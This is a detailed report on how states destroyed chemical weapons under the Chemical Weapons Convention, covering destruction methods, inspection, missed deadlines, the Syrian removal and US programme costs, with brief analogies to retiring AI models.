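Once a plant was running, the state sent a detailed plan at least 60 days before each year of destruction, listing the type and quantity of weapons it would destroy and the dates. Under the principle of levelling out, a state with a larger stock had to destroy more each year, so that all the possessor states would finish together and none would lose security during the process.

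### What counts as destroyed

Paragraph 12 sets two tests for destruction. The process must convert the chemicals in an "essentially irreversible way" into a form unsuitable for making chemical weapons, and it must make the munitions irreversibly "unusable as such". According to the commentary, the definition was meant to leave the choice of technique open. The word "essentially" is there because hardly any chemical reaction is strictly impossible to reverse. The words "as such" let the owner reuse the metal, so the steel in an artillery shell can go for scrap as long as it can no longer be used as a shell.

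Walker (2024), who spent 35 years on arms control at the British Foreign Office and worked on the negotiations, suggests what "essentially irreversible" probably meant. *Lessons from the Chemical Weapons Convention Negotiations and Implementation* gives the example of lewisite, a blister agent that contains arsenic. Destruction breaks up the lewisite, but the arsenic remains because it is an element. Somebody could recover it and make the agent again, but in practice it would be easier to start afresh. On this reading, an agent counts as destroyed once its residue is of no practical help in making it again.

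This test is workable, but other parts of the convention have to prevent rearmament, because destroying a stockpile leaves the owner's skill and industry intact. Walker concedes that a factory could recast scrap metal from old shells into new ones unless inspectors could search anywhere at short notice for new weapons.

Walker's test would work well for the last copy of an AI model, since anyone who wanted the model back would have to pay for most of the training again. Erasing a copy while others remain achieves almost nothing, unlike destroying a chemical shell, which reduces the arsenal even if there are a thousand more.

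Neutralised agent is a harder case for paragraph 12. Neutralisation means reacting the agent with another substance, usually water or a caustic solution, to form something less toxic. Clapham and Tang use sarin as their example. Sarin reacts with water to form a less toxic product, which can react with water again to form one that is less toxic still. Both products are on Schedule 2, the convention's second list of controlled chemicals, because of their connection with weapons. The OPCW's leaflet *Chemical Weapons Destruction* (2025) says that such products go through a second treatment, partly to make sure that nobody can regenerate the agent. Neutralisation alone is therefore best understood as most of the destruction process, but not all of it. It removes the immediate danger to people nearby, but the first test in paragraph 12 is whether somebody could make a weapon again.

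Paragraph 13 let each state choose its own method, except that it could not dump the weapons in water, bury them on land or burn them in open pits. Armies had disposed of unwanted chemical weapons in these ways for much of the twentieth century. Dumping and burial would not meet the definition of destruction anyway, because the agent remains. At Haerbaling in north-eastern China, the largest burial site for weapons abandoned by Japan, crews have been digging up and destroying munitions since 2014. According to the OPCW's review, teams across China had recovered about 90,000 abandoned items by August 2022 and still had more than a quarter of them to destroy.

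Burning chemical agent in an open pit can destroy it if the fire is hot enough, but nobody can control what drifts away or measure how much agent burned. The INF Treaty was much less strict. Its crews could burn rocket motors in the open and bury the casings, because they only had to ensure that the missile could not fly again.

The convention also allowed destruction only at specially designed and equipped plants, but these could be mobile. The US military put a transportable neutralisation system on a ship, the *Cape Ray*. The system could treat 5 to 25 tonnes a day, and Clapham and Tang list about 690 tonnes of mustard agent and other chemicals that it destroyed on board.

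### Furnaces, reaction tanks and armoured chambers

Most of the American sites that finished early used incineration. In the sequence Clapham and Tang describe, workers or machines take the weapon apart and drain it, and a furnace burns the agent at more than 1,000°C. A second furnace burns any dangerous substances left in the gas. A caustic scrubber then neutralises the acid gases, and a filter catches fine ash and dust. The ash and other solid residue still require disposal.

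Incineration can treat a wide range of agents, as well as the metal and explosives in munitions. US plants cut whole M55 rockets into pieces and fed them through incinerators, according to a 2012 study by the US National Academies. Five of the seven US sites that had finished destroying their stockpiles by then used incineration. The other two, in Maryland and Indiana, neutralised their agent, which was stored in bulk containers without explosives.

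The weak point of an incinerator is its chimney, because people living nearby have to trust the scrubber and filter to clean the exhaust. The National Academies committee noted that public sentiment had always heavily influenced the American programmes. The last two sites, Pueblo in Colorado and Blue Grass in Kentucky, came under a separate programme, Assembled Chemical Weapons Alternatives, and both were designed around neutralisation.

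Pueblo, Colorado, held mustard agent. The plan was to neutralise it with hot water and then have microbes digest the resulting liquid, called hydrolysate. The work began in 2015 and ended on 22 June 2023. Neutralisation needs no furnace for the agent, but it leaves a large volume of liquid waste, so the plant depends on the second stage to treat it.

Blue Grass had more trouble with its second stage. The National Research Council's *Interim Design Assessment for the Blue Grass Chemical Agent Destruction Pilot Plant* (2005) describes the Army's choice, supercritical water oxidation, which breaks down hydrolysate in water at about 650°C and 230 times atmospheric pressure. When the plant began draining nerve agent shells in January 2020, Bechtel (2020), one of the contractors, was still describing a two-stage process that would end in carbon dioxide, water and salts. Two years later, the Army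 was sending the hydrolysate by tanker truck to a commercial waste company in Texas, according to *Entire U.S. Stockpile of VX Nerve Agent Eliminated* (Campbell, 2022).

The rocket motors were another problem at Blue Grass. The original design had 18 machines for treating explosives and propellant, but the programme cut 15 of them to save money and decided to send the motors elsewhere. The National Academies committee pointed out that the plant could store only about a day and a quarter's worth of motors, while it planned to produce roughly 3,350 a month. If the trucks stopped, the machines that cut up the rockets would soon have to slow down or stop, even if the chemical process was working properly.

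Russia also neutralised nerve agent. At Shchuch'ye, in south-western Siberia, the plant drained the munitions, neutralised the agent and then, as a second stage, mixed the product with hot bitumen, the sticky black material in road surfaces. The mixture set solid. The OPCW says in its leaflet that bituminisation "irreversibly immobilises" the product, which means that it locks the residue up but does not necessarily break it down further. That probably satisfies Walker's test, since extracting an ingredient from a block of bitumen must be harder than making a new one, but it leaves blocks that weigh more than the original agent and need permanent storage. Russia finished destroying its declared stock in 2017. According to the OPCW's news page *Russian Federation*, its Executive Council also observed the work at Kizner, another of the Russian plants.

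Detonation chambers suit weapons that operators would rather not take apart. The operator puts the whole munition into a sealed, armoured vessel, where heat, pressure or both set off the explosives and break down the agent. The gas then goes through a combustion chamber, a scrubber and a filter, much as it does at an incinerator. Pueblo had three static detonation chambers and Blue Grass had two. Workers at Blue Grass used them for mustard shells from the 1940s. The site's project manager says in WTVQ's *All Mustard Agent Projectiles Now Destroyed at Richmond Depot* that they did so because the agent's age and impurities would have made it hard to destroy any other way. Leaking rockets also went into the chambers.

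The drawback is that chambers are slow. Blue Grass took from June 2019 to September 2021 to destroy a little over 15,000 mustard shells in a chamber, or about 560 a month. Its main plant, where robots took the weapons apart, later destroyed more than 51,000 sarin rockets in a year, or more than 4,000 a month. The comparison is rough because the weapons were different and the pandemic fell in the middle of the shell campaign. But a chamber takes only a small load at a time, so a country with hundreds of thousands of shells in good condition would have a reason to build a disassembly line.

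### How inspectors confirmed a tonne

Under paragraph 50, inspectors establish what the weapons are, how many there are, and that the plant has destroyed them. OPCW inspectors had access to the plant for as long as it was destroying weapons and normally stayed on site throughout, whereas INF inspectors came for a batch of missiles and then went home.

Inspectors had the right to check every stage of the route through the plant: the weapons on arrival, the temporary holding area, the type and quantity going into the machines, the process itself, the end product and the mutilation of the metal parts. According to the commentary, this meant they could verify that the plant was a closed system from which no one could remove agent. Safety rules kept inspectors out of some areas, and each facility agreement limited their access by defining where the "facility" began and ended.

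Inspectors could not stand beside a robot that was draining nerve agent, so they relied on instruments for much of the checking. They could install their own, and they could use the plant's after testing them. The host could also test the inspectors' instruments, presumably to make sure they measured only what they were supposed to. If a monitor gave an odd reading, the Secretariat had to find out immediately whether the cause was an equipment failure or activity at the plant, and inspect in person if necessary. Inspectors also reviewed destruction records and camera footage. By 2022, according to the OPCW's review, they had become efficient enough that about five inspectors were enough at each of the two remaining American plants.

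Inspectors used sampling to check the contents of the munitions they counted. Munitions tagged at the storage site were due for sampling when they reached the plant. Inspectors could also tag more munitions in the plant's holding area, watch the plant's chemists analyse samples during destruction, and take their own samples if necessary.

The sarin rockets at Blue Grass give an idea of what a tonne meant in practice. Campbell puts the agent left at the depot in spring 2022, when the sarin rockets were the only campaign still to come, at 277 US tons, or about 251 tonnes. Divided among some 51,000 rockets, this comes to a little under five kilograms each:

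251,000 kg ÷ 51,000 rockets ≈ 4.9 kg per rocket

A tonne of sarin therefore filled about 200 rockets, which the plant would take ten hours to process at its planned peak rate of 20 an hour. Inspectors could count the rockets exactly, but the weight of agent in each one started as a nominal figure in a declaration. The OPCW's total of 72,304.34 tonnes looks more precise than any such method could be. It is best read as the weight that governments declared, backed by a careful count and enough sampling to make cheating risky.

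At the end of each phase of destruction, inspectors inventoried what had left storage and what remained. Within 60 days of the end of each year, the state reported how much it had destroyed at each plant, and the Secretariat confirmed the figure. This bookkeeping works because a rocket can be in only one place, so if 200 leave the bunker and 200 go through the cutting machine, none are missing.

### The last M55 rocket

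The M55 rocket is almost seven feet long and carries about ten pounds of nerve agent, according to *Expert panel reviews long debated chemical rockethandling, disposal options*, an announcement of the National Academies study. The M55s at Blue Grass were made in American factories between 1961 and 1965. Each came in a fibreglass tube that served as both packaging and launcher.

The last weapon, filled with sarin, sat for most of its life in an earth-covered bunker at the depot. To the OPCW it was one item in an inventory, listed by type, calibre and nominal fill. At least four hours before a shipment left the bunkers, the inspectors' team leader had to receive written notice of the number and type of weapons, the expected departure and arrival times, and whether any were tagged. The final delivery to the plant was on 3 July 2023.

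DVIDS, the US military's media service, published film from the plant with captions that describe what happened to rockets next. The rockets arrived on pallets inside a sealed transport container, and workers tested the air inside for agent before opening the door. They then cut the bands off the pallets and checked the rockets for leaks with a scanner that produced an image much like an X-ray. Any leaking rocket would go to a detonation chamber. The rest went onto a conveyor, and machines handled them from there.

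Operators placed the last rocket on the conveyor on 7 July. In a blast-proof room, a robot set it upright in a machine that cut through the tube and then the joint between the warhead and the motor. In the next room, another machine punched two holes in the warhead and drained it. The sarin was then neutralised with water and caustic, and staff had to confirm that it was gone before they pumped the resulting hydrolysate into holding tanks.

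*Last Chemical Weapon Destroyed at Blue Grass Army Depot* (2023), from the Blue Grass Chemical Stockpile Outreach Office, describes where the parts of the dismantled rocket went. Trucks took hydrolysate to Texas for further treatment. Uncontaminated motors went to Anniston, Alabama, to be destroyed in another detonation chamber. Robots had sealed the drained warhead in a metal container, which was stored at the depot with thousands of others.

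The OPCW declared the work complete that same day and said it would keep monitoring waste disposal at Pueblo and Blue Grass. The outreach office was then still treating the stored warheads as material that needed special security, because they might contain residual agent. Workers did not finish heating the 68,000 warheads in the detonation chambers until September 2025, according to Snyder (2025), in *Blue Grass Army Depot's chemical weapons disposal plant finishes destroying secondary waste*.

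Under paragraph 12, the OPCW had a strong case for its July 2023 announcement where the munitions were concerned. A warhead with two holes in it and no motor is unusable, and nobody would try to rebuild an arsenal from 68,000 of them. The case is weaker for the chemicals, because any agent left inside the warheads had not yet been converted and some of the hydrolysate had not yet reached Texas. The amounts of agent were small and under guard, so the announcement did no obvious harm. But paragraph 12 describes a process and does not specify the step at which a weapon stops being counted, and at Blue Grass the steps were more than two years apart.

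## Why the missile deadline was met and the chemical deadlines were missed

No state with chemical weapons met the convention's original deadline of 29 April 2007 for destroying them all. Albania, which had 16 tonnes, came closest, finishing about ten weeks late. By contrast, the two parties to the INF Treaty had met their three-year deadline. States missed the chemical deadlines for several reasons, not all of them related to chemistry.

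### The schedule and the extensions

The convention's annex (in the text hosted by FAS) sets the timetable for destroying Category 1 weapons, which are based on the most dangerous chemicals. A possessor state had to finish testing its first destruction plant within two years of the convention's entry into force, then destroy 1 per cent of these weapons within three years, 20 per cent within five, 45 per cent within seven and all of them within ten. It had only five years to destroy its Category 2 and 3 weapons, in equal yearly instalments.

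Because the steps were percentages, they implemented levelling out. Russia started with about 12,000 tonnes more than the United States. If both had kept to the schedule, the gap would have shrunk to less than 7,000 tonnes after seven years and to zero after ten.

The slow start gave states time to build plants and learn to run them, but it left 55 per cent of the weapons for the last three years. A state could meet the early deadlines and still be far from ready for the later ones. The United States reached 1 per cent in September 1997 and 20 per cent in July 2001, both ahead of time, according to *Train Wreck* (Koplow, 2013), a legal study of the American violation. But by March 2004, a month before the 45 per cent deadline, it had destroyed only 27.6 per cent, and it did not reach 45 per cent until 2007, according to *The Chemical Disarmament and the United States* (Nayan, 2023).

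Levelling out had broken down by then. When the United States had destroyed 20 per cent of its stockpile, Russia had destroyed nothing, and its first plant did not start work until December 2002. The Americans carried on anyway because they no longer wanted the weapons. Tucker, in *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, notes that Congress had ordered the destruction of the main stockpile in November 1985, long before the convention existed. The Pentagon already considered 90 per cent of it obsolete.

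A state that expected to miss one of the early deadlines could ask for more time at least 180 days beforehand, but an extension did not move the next deadline or the final one. To move the final deadline, the state had to apply by 29 April 2006, giving its reasons and a detailed plan. The Executive Council made a recommendation, and the Conference of the States Parties, the yearly meeting of all the members, decided. Any extension had to be "the minimum necessary" and could "in no case" run past 29 April 2012, 15 years after the convention took effect. During the extension, the state had to report on its progress every 90 days.

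The negotiators wrote the extension clause with Russia in mind. Koplow quotes Stephen Ledogar, an American negotiator, who told the Senate in 1994 that the Russians had warned of trouble with a ten-year limit. So the negotiators kept the limit but allowed for an extension as "an unlikely, but not entirely impossible event". Every state with a 2007 deadline received an extension except Albania, which never asked for one. When the United States obtained its extension to 2012, it already estimated that it would destroy only about two-thirds of its stock by then.

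### Who finished when

| State | Declared stock (tonnes) | Original deadline | Latest extension | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albania | 16 | 29 April 2007 | None | July 2007 |
| South Korea | Not published | 29 April 2007 | 31 December 2008 | July 2008 |
| India | Not published | 29 April 2007 | 28 April 2009 | March 2009 |
| Libya | About 1,400 | 29 April 2007 | 29 April 2012 | Category 1 in January 2014, the rest in November 2017 |
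| Russia | About 40,000 | 29 April 2007 | 29 April 2012 | September 2017 |
| United States | About 28,000 | 29 April 2007 | 29 April 2012 | July 2023 |
| Syria | About 1,300 | Mid-2014 | None | January 2016 |
| Iraq | Unknown | "As soon as possible" | None | March 2018 |

South Korea was so secretive about its weapons that even the decision granting its extension, the OPCW's *Request by a State Party for an Extension of the Final Deadline* (2006), does not name the country. Koplow repeats an estimate of about 2,000 tonnes each for South Korea and India. That must be too high, because subtracting the other known stocks from the declared world total leaves only about 2,000 tonnes for the two countries together.

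Iraq joined the convention in 2009, after the ten-year destruction period had ended, so it had no fixed deadline. It declared the remains of weapons in two bunkers that coalition aircraft had bombed in 1991. The bunkers were too dangerous for anyone to enter and count the contents.

Over the whole period, members destroyed less than two-fifths as much per year as the ten-year deadline implied:

actual rate: 72,304 tonnes ÷ 26.2 years ≈ 2,760 tonnes a year

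rate for a ten-year deadline: 72,304 tonnes ÷ 10 years ≈ 7,230 tonnes a year

The comparison is rough, because Libya, Iraq and Syria joined after 1997, but their stocks were too small to change it much. The pace also varied widely around the average. By April 2008, 11 years in, members had destroyed 37 per cent of the agent, according to The Daily Star's *New deadline set to rid world of chemical weapons*. They destroyed about as much again in the next four years. In 2011, with large plants running in both Russia and the United States, the OPCW verified the destruction of about 6,429 tonnes. Once the plants existed, members could therefore nearly reach the required rate. Most of the delay came from getting the plants built and permitted.

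### What the 2011 decision did

OPCW's *Final Extended Deadline of 29 April 2012* (2011), the Conference's decision on the subject, notes that extensions beyond that date "are not possible". The American target of 30 September 2023 was therefore not another extension, though some accounts describe it as one. Nayan mentions a further extension to 2023. Rozei writes that the OPCW gave the United States two five-year extensions, but these would have run only from April 2007 to April 2017.

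By late 2011, Libya, Russia and the United States had all told the OPCW that they would miss their deadlines. The Conference decided that if they did, they must finish "in the shortest time possible" and give the Executive Council a detailed plan, including a "planned completion date" that they proposed themselves. The Council would note the plan but did not have to approve the date. The United States' planned date was in September 2023. It finished in July 2023, more than two months early by its own plan but more than 11 years after the treaty deadline.

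The decision also placed the late states under closer supervision. They had to brief the Council at every regular session and the full Conference every year, and explain what they were doing to speed up. The OPCW's Director-General reported separately, using information from the inspectors, so members did not have to rely on the late states' own accounts. Each late state had to invite delegations to visit its destruction plants and, if possible, meet members of its parliament. This last requirement was sensible, because a parliament controls the money and laws that a destruction programme depends on.

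The members could have been harsher, since Article XII of the convention lets the Conference suspend a member's rights and privileges and refer grave cases to the United Nations. Asada (2014), in *The OPCW’s Arrangements for Missed Destruction Deadlines Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, explains that the Conference can suspend a state's rights only after the Executive Council has asked the state to correct the problem within a set time and the state has failed to do so. The Council never made such a request. Asada classes the outcome as an informal noncompliance procedure, a way of bringing a state back into compliance without formally accusing it of anything.

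In July 2011, Iran's ambassador argued that a missed deadline would be noncompliance and should go before the Security Council, the Arms Control Association reported. Iran also alleged that the United States meant to keep some of its weapons, which the American delegation flatly denied in *U.S. Exercises the Right of Reply to Iran*. In December, the decision passed by 101 votes to 1. Iran voted against it, objecting that the text did not recognise any noncompliance or set a firm time limit.

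Iran was wrong about American intentions, but its legal argument had merit. Koplow, who has no sympathy for Iran's motives, also concludes that both large possessors were in "material breach" and that none of the usual excuses in international law applies. The decision stated that the delays had nothing to do with the three states' commitment to disarm, but it did not excuse the delays or rule on whether they breached the treaty.

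The states that missed their deadlines therefore faced extra reports, visits and some embarrassment, but they kept their votes. According to the OPCW (2011), the same Conference elected Libya and Russia to new terms on the Executive Council, which would review their progress. Koplow thinks American diplomats served their country badly by talking their way out of censure, because the United States has a long-term interest in strict compliance with arms control treaties.

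A penalty would probably have achieved little, though, since suspending the American vote would not have finished the plant in Kentucky any sooner. The lenient approach worked because Russia and the United States both wanted to be rid of the weapons. It would have given the OPCW much less influence over a government that was stalling on purpose. Inspectors can report that a plant is behind schedule, but they cannot easily tell whether the government is trying to meet the deadline.

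### Why the United States was late

In 1985 American officials expected to finish destroying the country's chemical weapons in 1994. In 1993 they expected to finish in 2003, in 1998 they said 2007, in 2001 they said 2011, and in 2012 they said 2023. Each estimate put the end about a decade away. Koplow takes most of these dates from a chronology by the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington. Much of what follows draws on his account of what went wrong.

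The Army had tried neutralisation in the 1970s and found it slow and expensive, so in the mid-1980s it chose incineration. It once considered building only three incinerators on the mainland and bringing the weapons to them. People along the possible routes opposed moving nerve agent by truck and train, and in 1994 Congress banned moving chemical weapons out of the state where they were stored. The United States therefore had to build a destruction plant at each of its nine storage sites, some of which held only a small part of the stockpile.

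Each plant needed federal and state permits and an environmental impact statement. If engineers changed the design, or sometimes just the software, they might have to get a modified permit from the regulators. After construction, crews spent a long time testing every system before they could bring in live agent. In 1994 a Pentagon official, Harold Smith, correctly told senators that the ten-year timetable was "technically well within our grasp", but that nobody could predict the effects of permits and lawsuits.

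Many people near the storage sites also objected to the incinerators, fearing what might come out of the chimneys. The Army replied that the National Academy of Sciences had found incineration safe. Congress sided with the residents at two sites, Pueblo and Blue Grass, and in 2000 it barred construction at Blue Grass until the programme had demonstrated six alternatives. Nobody had yet shown that any of them would work at the required scale.

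These two sites held about a tenth of the American stockpile. The other seven sites had destroyed the rest by January 2012, three months before the absolute deadline. The United States then destroyed nothing for about three years, because neither of the last two plants was ready. Its ambassador to the OPCW described the destruction programme during this period as a construction programme.

In 2010 the Pentagon told Congress that sending the remaining weapons to the existing incinerators was the only option with a reasonable chance of finishing by 2017. The 1994 law made this illegal, even though Congress had since passed another law requiring the Army to finish by the end of 2017.

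The convention required members to give the highest priority to the safety of people and the environment. When the Senate approved it in 1997, one of its conditions was that the president look for safer alternatives to incineration, even if that meant asking for an extension. It would therefore be unfair to call the neighbours' opposition obstruction. Craig Williams, who led the citizens' advisory commission at Blue Grass, told Rozei that the main challenge had been getting the military to give up a technology it had chosen with no public input. If the Army had consulted residents in the 1980s, the dispute might have taken place ten years earlier.

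Other delays were more ordinary. The largest incinerator, at Tooele in Utah, was shut from July 2002 to March 2003 after a worker came into contact with nerve agent. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the programme moved resources to sites where large tanks of agent seemed vulnerable to terrorists. One of those sites finished almost two years early, but the move disrupted plans elsewhere. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2003 that the programme was "in turmoil" and blamed shifting leadership and poor planning. Budget cuts in 2006 slowed work on the last two plants.

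### Why Russia was late

Russia had trouble mainly at the start. It inherited the world's largest stockpile just as its economy was collapsing, and it could not pay for the destruction plants. The United States, Germany and other countries offered help, but they and Russia argued for years about how much each should contribute, who would be liable for an accident, and how much access the donors would have. American officials also questioned Russia's choice of neutralisation over incineration, which Russia rejected as primitive. They worried that someone might be able to recover usable agent after the first stage of neutralisation.

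Russia reached the 1 per cent step in April 2003, three years late. That year the General Accounting Office thought the whole job might take 40 years, but it took less than 15. By the April 2012 deadline Russia had built plants at all seven of its storage sites and destroyed 24,961 tonnes, only 62 per cent of its stock. This was slightly more than the 24,924 tonnes the United States had destroyed by then.

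Russia's late start explains its entire breach of the 15-year limit. Russia took 14 years and 9 or 10 months from its first operations to its last. If it had started on the day the convention took effect and worked at the same average speed, it would have finished in February 2012, about two months before the 15-year limit but nearly five years after the ten-year deadline.

In his opening statement to the 2011 Conference, the Director-General said the American and Russian delays had causes "that were not anticipated during the negotiations". That is true of the dispute over incineration, but the negotiators did anticipate Russia's lack of money and included an extension clause because of it.

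### Syria's stock, 2013 to 2016

The removal of Syria's declared weapons is the best test of how much of this delay was unavoidable. In August 2013 rockets filled with sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus, and the United States threatened air strikes. On 14 September Russia and the United States agreed on a plan to eliminate Syria's chemical weapons, and Syria submitted its accession to the convention the same day. The Executive Council adopted a timetable on 27 September, more than two weeks before the convention was in force for Syria, as Asada notes. The UN Security Council backed the timetable with a resolution, and Syria had until the middle of 2014 to comply.

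Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes at sites scattered across a country at war. Nobody could have built a destruction plant there, so the OPCW and the United Nations arranged to ship the chemicals abroad, but they had to find somewhere to send them. Albania, which had already destroyed its own stock, seemed willing to take them, but its government refused in November 2013 after thousands of Albanians protested. The United States instead provided the *Cape Ray*, a ship equipped to neutralise chemicals.

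Syrian crews drove the chemicals to the port of Latakia, where Danish and Norwegian ships collected them. The first load left on 7 January 2014 and the last on 23 June, more than four months late. Over the summer, the crew of the *Cape Ray* spent about six weeks in the Mediterranean neutralising the most dangerous chemicals. Commercial plants in Europe and the United States took the rest and the ship's liquid waste, and a plant in Texas destroyed the last of this material in January 2016.

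The destruction of Syria's stock also finished late, by a year and a half. But about eight months after joining the Convention, the Syrian government no longer had anything on its list, though the list was incomplete. For the people who had reason to fear those weapons, the date the chemicals left the country mattered far more than the date a plant in Texas burned the last of them.

### Which explanations hold up

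The chemical work started slowly because the agents were so toxic that states had to build new plants to destroy them. INF crews needed no new plants and carried out the first eliminations within two months of the treaty's entry into force. The INF negotiators knew how to destroy a missile when they set their deadline, but the drafters of the chemical deadline had to guess how long destruction would take, because much of the technology that states would use did not yet exist on the necessary scale.

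However, toxicity alone does not explain how long the work took. Syria's chemicals were also extremely dangerous, but almost all of them were in bulk containers, and many were unmixed ingredients. The United States also destroyed its bulk agent relatively quickly. Munitions that held both agent and explosives were the hard part. But American incinerators had destroyed rockets full of nerve agent by 2012, so the chemistry cannot explain the 11 years that followed.

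Whether the owner could move the weapons mattered more than how many sites held them. The Soviet Union had missiles and equipment at 130 sites but eliminated them at only eight. Syria's chemicals all left through one port. Russia stored its chemical weapons at seven sites and the United States at nine, but they had to build a plant at every one.

People living nearby could delay a chemical plant in Colorado or Kentucky for years, and in Albania they stopped one in about a week. A ship in international waters had no neighbours. The INF Treaty's elimination sites were mostly on remote military land, and the work there was quick and left little behind for anyone to object to. The need for local consent is probably the best explanation for the last decade of the American chemical programme, since the incinerators had the capacity to destroy the remaining weapons but the law prohibited moving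 them there.

Money explains Russia's late start but not much of the American delay. Congress generally paid for the programme, even when costs rose steeply.

Political priority is the hardest explanation to test, because governments tend to find a task urgent when it is also feasible. Under the INF Treaty, each side wanted the other's missiles gone and could see from month to month whether the other was keeping up. Syria was under threat of attack. By contrast, nobody abroad was much afraid of the old shells in Colorado, and the American government put safety, local opinion and the transport ban ahead of the deadline whenever they conflicted. CBW Events, a group that reports on OPCW meetings, found in 2013 that most governments attributed the overruns to technical and economic causes rather than unwillingness. That was a fair judgment of Russian and American motives, but a government can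 be willing to disarm and still rank the deadline below its other concerns.

The political explanations would still apply to an agreement to retire AI models, but the chemical one would not, since deleting files does not require a purpose-built plant or leave toxic waste. Users and companies that depend on a model could press for exemptions, much as Kentucky residents pressed for a different technology, and probably in far greater numbers. The American record is a warning, because the Congress that wanted the weapons destroyed also passed the laws that made the country late.

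### The weapons Japan left in China

The convention makes Japan responsible for destroying the chemical weapons that its forces abandoned in China during and after the Second World War, and the deadlines for that work are still running. The rules are looser than for stockpiles. Asada explains that members can relax the time limit for weapons made between 1925 and 1946 that have deteriorated too far to use, and that special rules apply if such weapons were also abandoned. Japan could therefore get a lawful deadline after April 2012, which the United States could not. The Executive Council backed one in February 2012, according to a news report that Koplow cites.

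China believes Japan has had long enough. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reports that at a meeting in The Hague on 25 November 2026, the Chinese delegation said Japan had missed four deadlines and warned that it could miss a fifth in 2027, when the latest plan, adopted in 2022, expires. The delegation also said that Japan had cut its budget for the work by 22 per cent in 2026 while spending more on defence. Shen Bo, a Chinese representative, called on Japan to give accurate information on burial sites, speed up the digging, and take responsibility for contaminated soil and water.

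Japan accepts the obligation, but at OPCW meetings its representatives have generally described the work as a joint project, with successive plans that the two governments drew up together and the Executive Council considered. They attribute the delays to the difficulty of finding and lifting corroded shells safely, and to the pandemic, which kept Japanese specialists out of China.

The two accounts disagree more about blame than about dates. Four target dates passed with the work unfinished, as China says, but if members agreed to a new date each time, Japan was not in breach in the way Russia and the United States were after April 2012. Japan's crews also do not know how many weapons are buried, a problem neither of those countries had with its stockpile, so every deadline has rested on an estimate. Unless the expensive construction is already over, the budget cut is harder to defend on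 these grounds, because the remaining shells will be no easier to find with less money.

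## What destruction cost and who paid

Most public information about the cost of destroying chemical weapons comes from the United States, where Congress funded the work year by year and its auditors repeatedly asked why costs were rising. Russia's figures are less complete, and nobody produced a separate report on the cost of destroying the INF Treaty missiles.

### The American estimates, 1985 to 2023

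The first estimate was about $1.7 billion. According to GAO's *Chemical Munitions* (1985), that was what the Army expected to pay to build and run a destruction plant at every storage site. (GAO is the General Accounting Office, which became the Government Accountability Office in 2004.)

In April 1991 the Army told Congress that its estimate for destroying the chemical stockpile had risen from $3.1 billion to $6.5 billion (GAO, *Chemical Weapons’ Stockpile Destruction*). The estimate was $8.6 billion in December 1993 and $11 billion in January 1995, when GAO warned in *Chemical Stockpile Disposal Program Review* (1995) that even this was too low. Two years later it was $12.4 billion, and Hinton (1997), in *Chemical Weapons and Materiel*, told a House subcommittee on GAO's behalf to expect further increases. The Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2003) reported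 a rise of 80 per cent, from $13.2 billion to $23.7 billion. By September 2008 the total was $35.4 billion, the sum of two entries in the Department of Defense's *SAR Program Acquisition Cost Summary* (2008): $27.4 billion for the Army's main programme and $8.0 billion for the separate programme at Pueblo and Blue Grass.

None of these sums is adjusted to the prices of a single year. The Pentagon's are in "then-year" dollars, which count each year's spending at that year's prices and include a forecast of inflation for the years still to come. Inflation alone therefore makes a programme that runs for decades look more expensive. The 2008 summary also gives the total in 1994 prices, as $28.0 billion. American consumer prices rose by a little under 40 per cent between 1985 and 1994, so the original $1.7 billion, if it was in 1985 prices, would have been about $2.3 billion in 1994. On that basis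 the estimate had grown about twelvefold by 2008, compared with about 21-fold in unadjusted dollars. Inflation explains some of the growth, but far from most of it.

The programme also took on more work. The 1985 estimate covered destruction plants, while the later totals for the main programme include emergency planning for nearby towns and some work on weapons outside the stockpile, such as old shells found in the ground.

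The final bill has to be pieced together from two Pentagon estimates, which total $38.7 billion in then-year dollars. The Department of Defense's *Selected Acquisition Report (SAR)* (2022) gives the last full estimate for Pueblo and Blue Grass, $14.3 billion. The Department of Defense's *Selected Acquisition Report (SAR) Summary Tables* (2011) gives an estimate of $24.4 billion for the main programme as of December 2010, about a year before that programme's sites destroyed their last weapons.

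Press reports in July 2023 gave slightly higher figures. Axios' *U.S. destroys last of massive chemical weapons stockpile* (2023) quotes an estimate of around $40 billion from John Isaacs of the Council for a Livable World, a disarmament group. The Salt Lake Tribune (2023) put the cost at close to $42 billion, which it said was 2,900 per cent over an early official projection of $1.4 billion. That percentage ignores several decades of inflation, so it overstates the real overrun. About $40 billion in unadjusted dollars is a reasonable figure for the total.

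### What the money bought

Much of the money went on preparation. By March 1997, Congress had appropriated about $4 billion for the stockpile programme, but two of the nine planned plants were running, and they had destroyed 4 per cent of the weapons.

Keeping a plant open was expensive. In *Chemical Agents and Munitions Destruction, Defense* (2010), the Department of Defense asked Congress for $231 million to run the plant in Utah for the 2011 fiscal year, $184 million for the one in Oregon and $177 million for the one in Alabama. Most of that money was presumably for staff, maintenance and monitoring, which a plant needs however much it destroys. A year's delay at a working incinerator therefore cost roughly $200 million.

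In its early estimates, the Army assumed that its plants would run much better than they did. At the prototype on Johnston Atoll, it had planned to destroy up to 33 M55 rockets an hour. It cut that figure to 24 after tests, but from January to August 1994 the plant averaged seven. The Army had also planned for crews to work around the clock, but breakdowns, management problems and a hurricane held the plant to about eight hours a day. GAO thought 14 rockets an hour was realistic. That rate would have added 73 weeks to the rocket schedule and $113 million to the cost, or up to $348 million if work on other munitions was equally slow.

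In December 2010, the Pentagon cut its cost estimate for the main programme by $1.3 billion, almost entirely because the remaining incinerators were working faster than expected and would close sooner. This is probably the clearest evidence that the Army's costs depended mainly on how long the work took.

The combined estimate for Pueblo and Blue Grass, by contrast, rose from $8.0 billion in 2008 to $12.1 billion in June 2017, according to the DoD Inspector General's *Chemical Demilitarization–Assembled Chemical Weapons Alternatives Program* (2018). By December 2022 it had reached $14.3 billion. American law requires the Pentagon to notify Congress when the unit cost of a major programme rises too far above plan. For this programme, the unit was a ton of agent to be destroyed. The programme reported breaches of the limit in 2006, 2010 and 2017. In 2010, when the cost per ton was 39 per cent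 over plan, officials attributed the increase mainly to higher material prices, more staff at higher wages, and design changes that required more construction material. They also allowed more for risk because some of the equipment was the first of its kind.

The buildings for the two plants, funded through the military construction account, cost $1.35 billion, less than a tenth of the plants' total cost. The rest was recorded as research and development because the plants were legally pilot plants. That heading covers machinery and years of operation as well as laboratory work, so the published totals do not cleanly separate the cost of designing a plant from the cost of running it.

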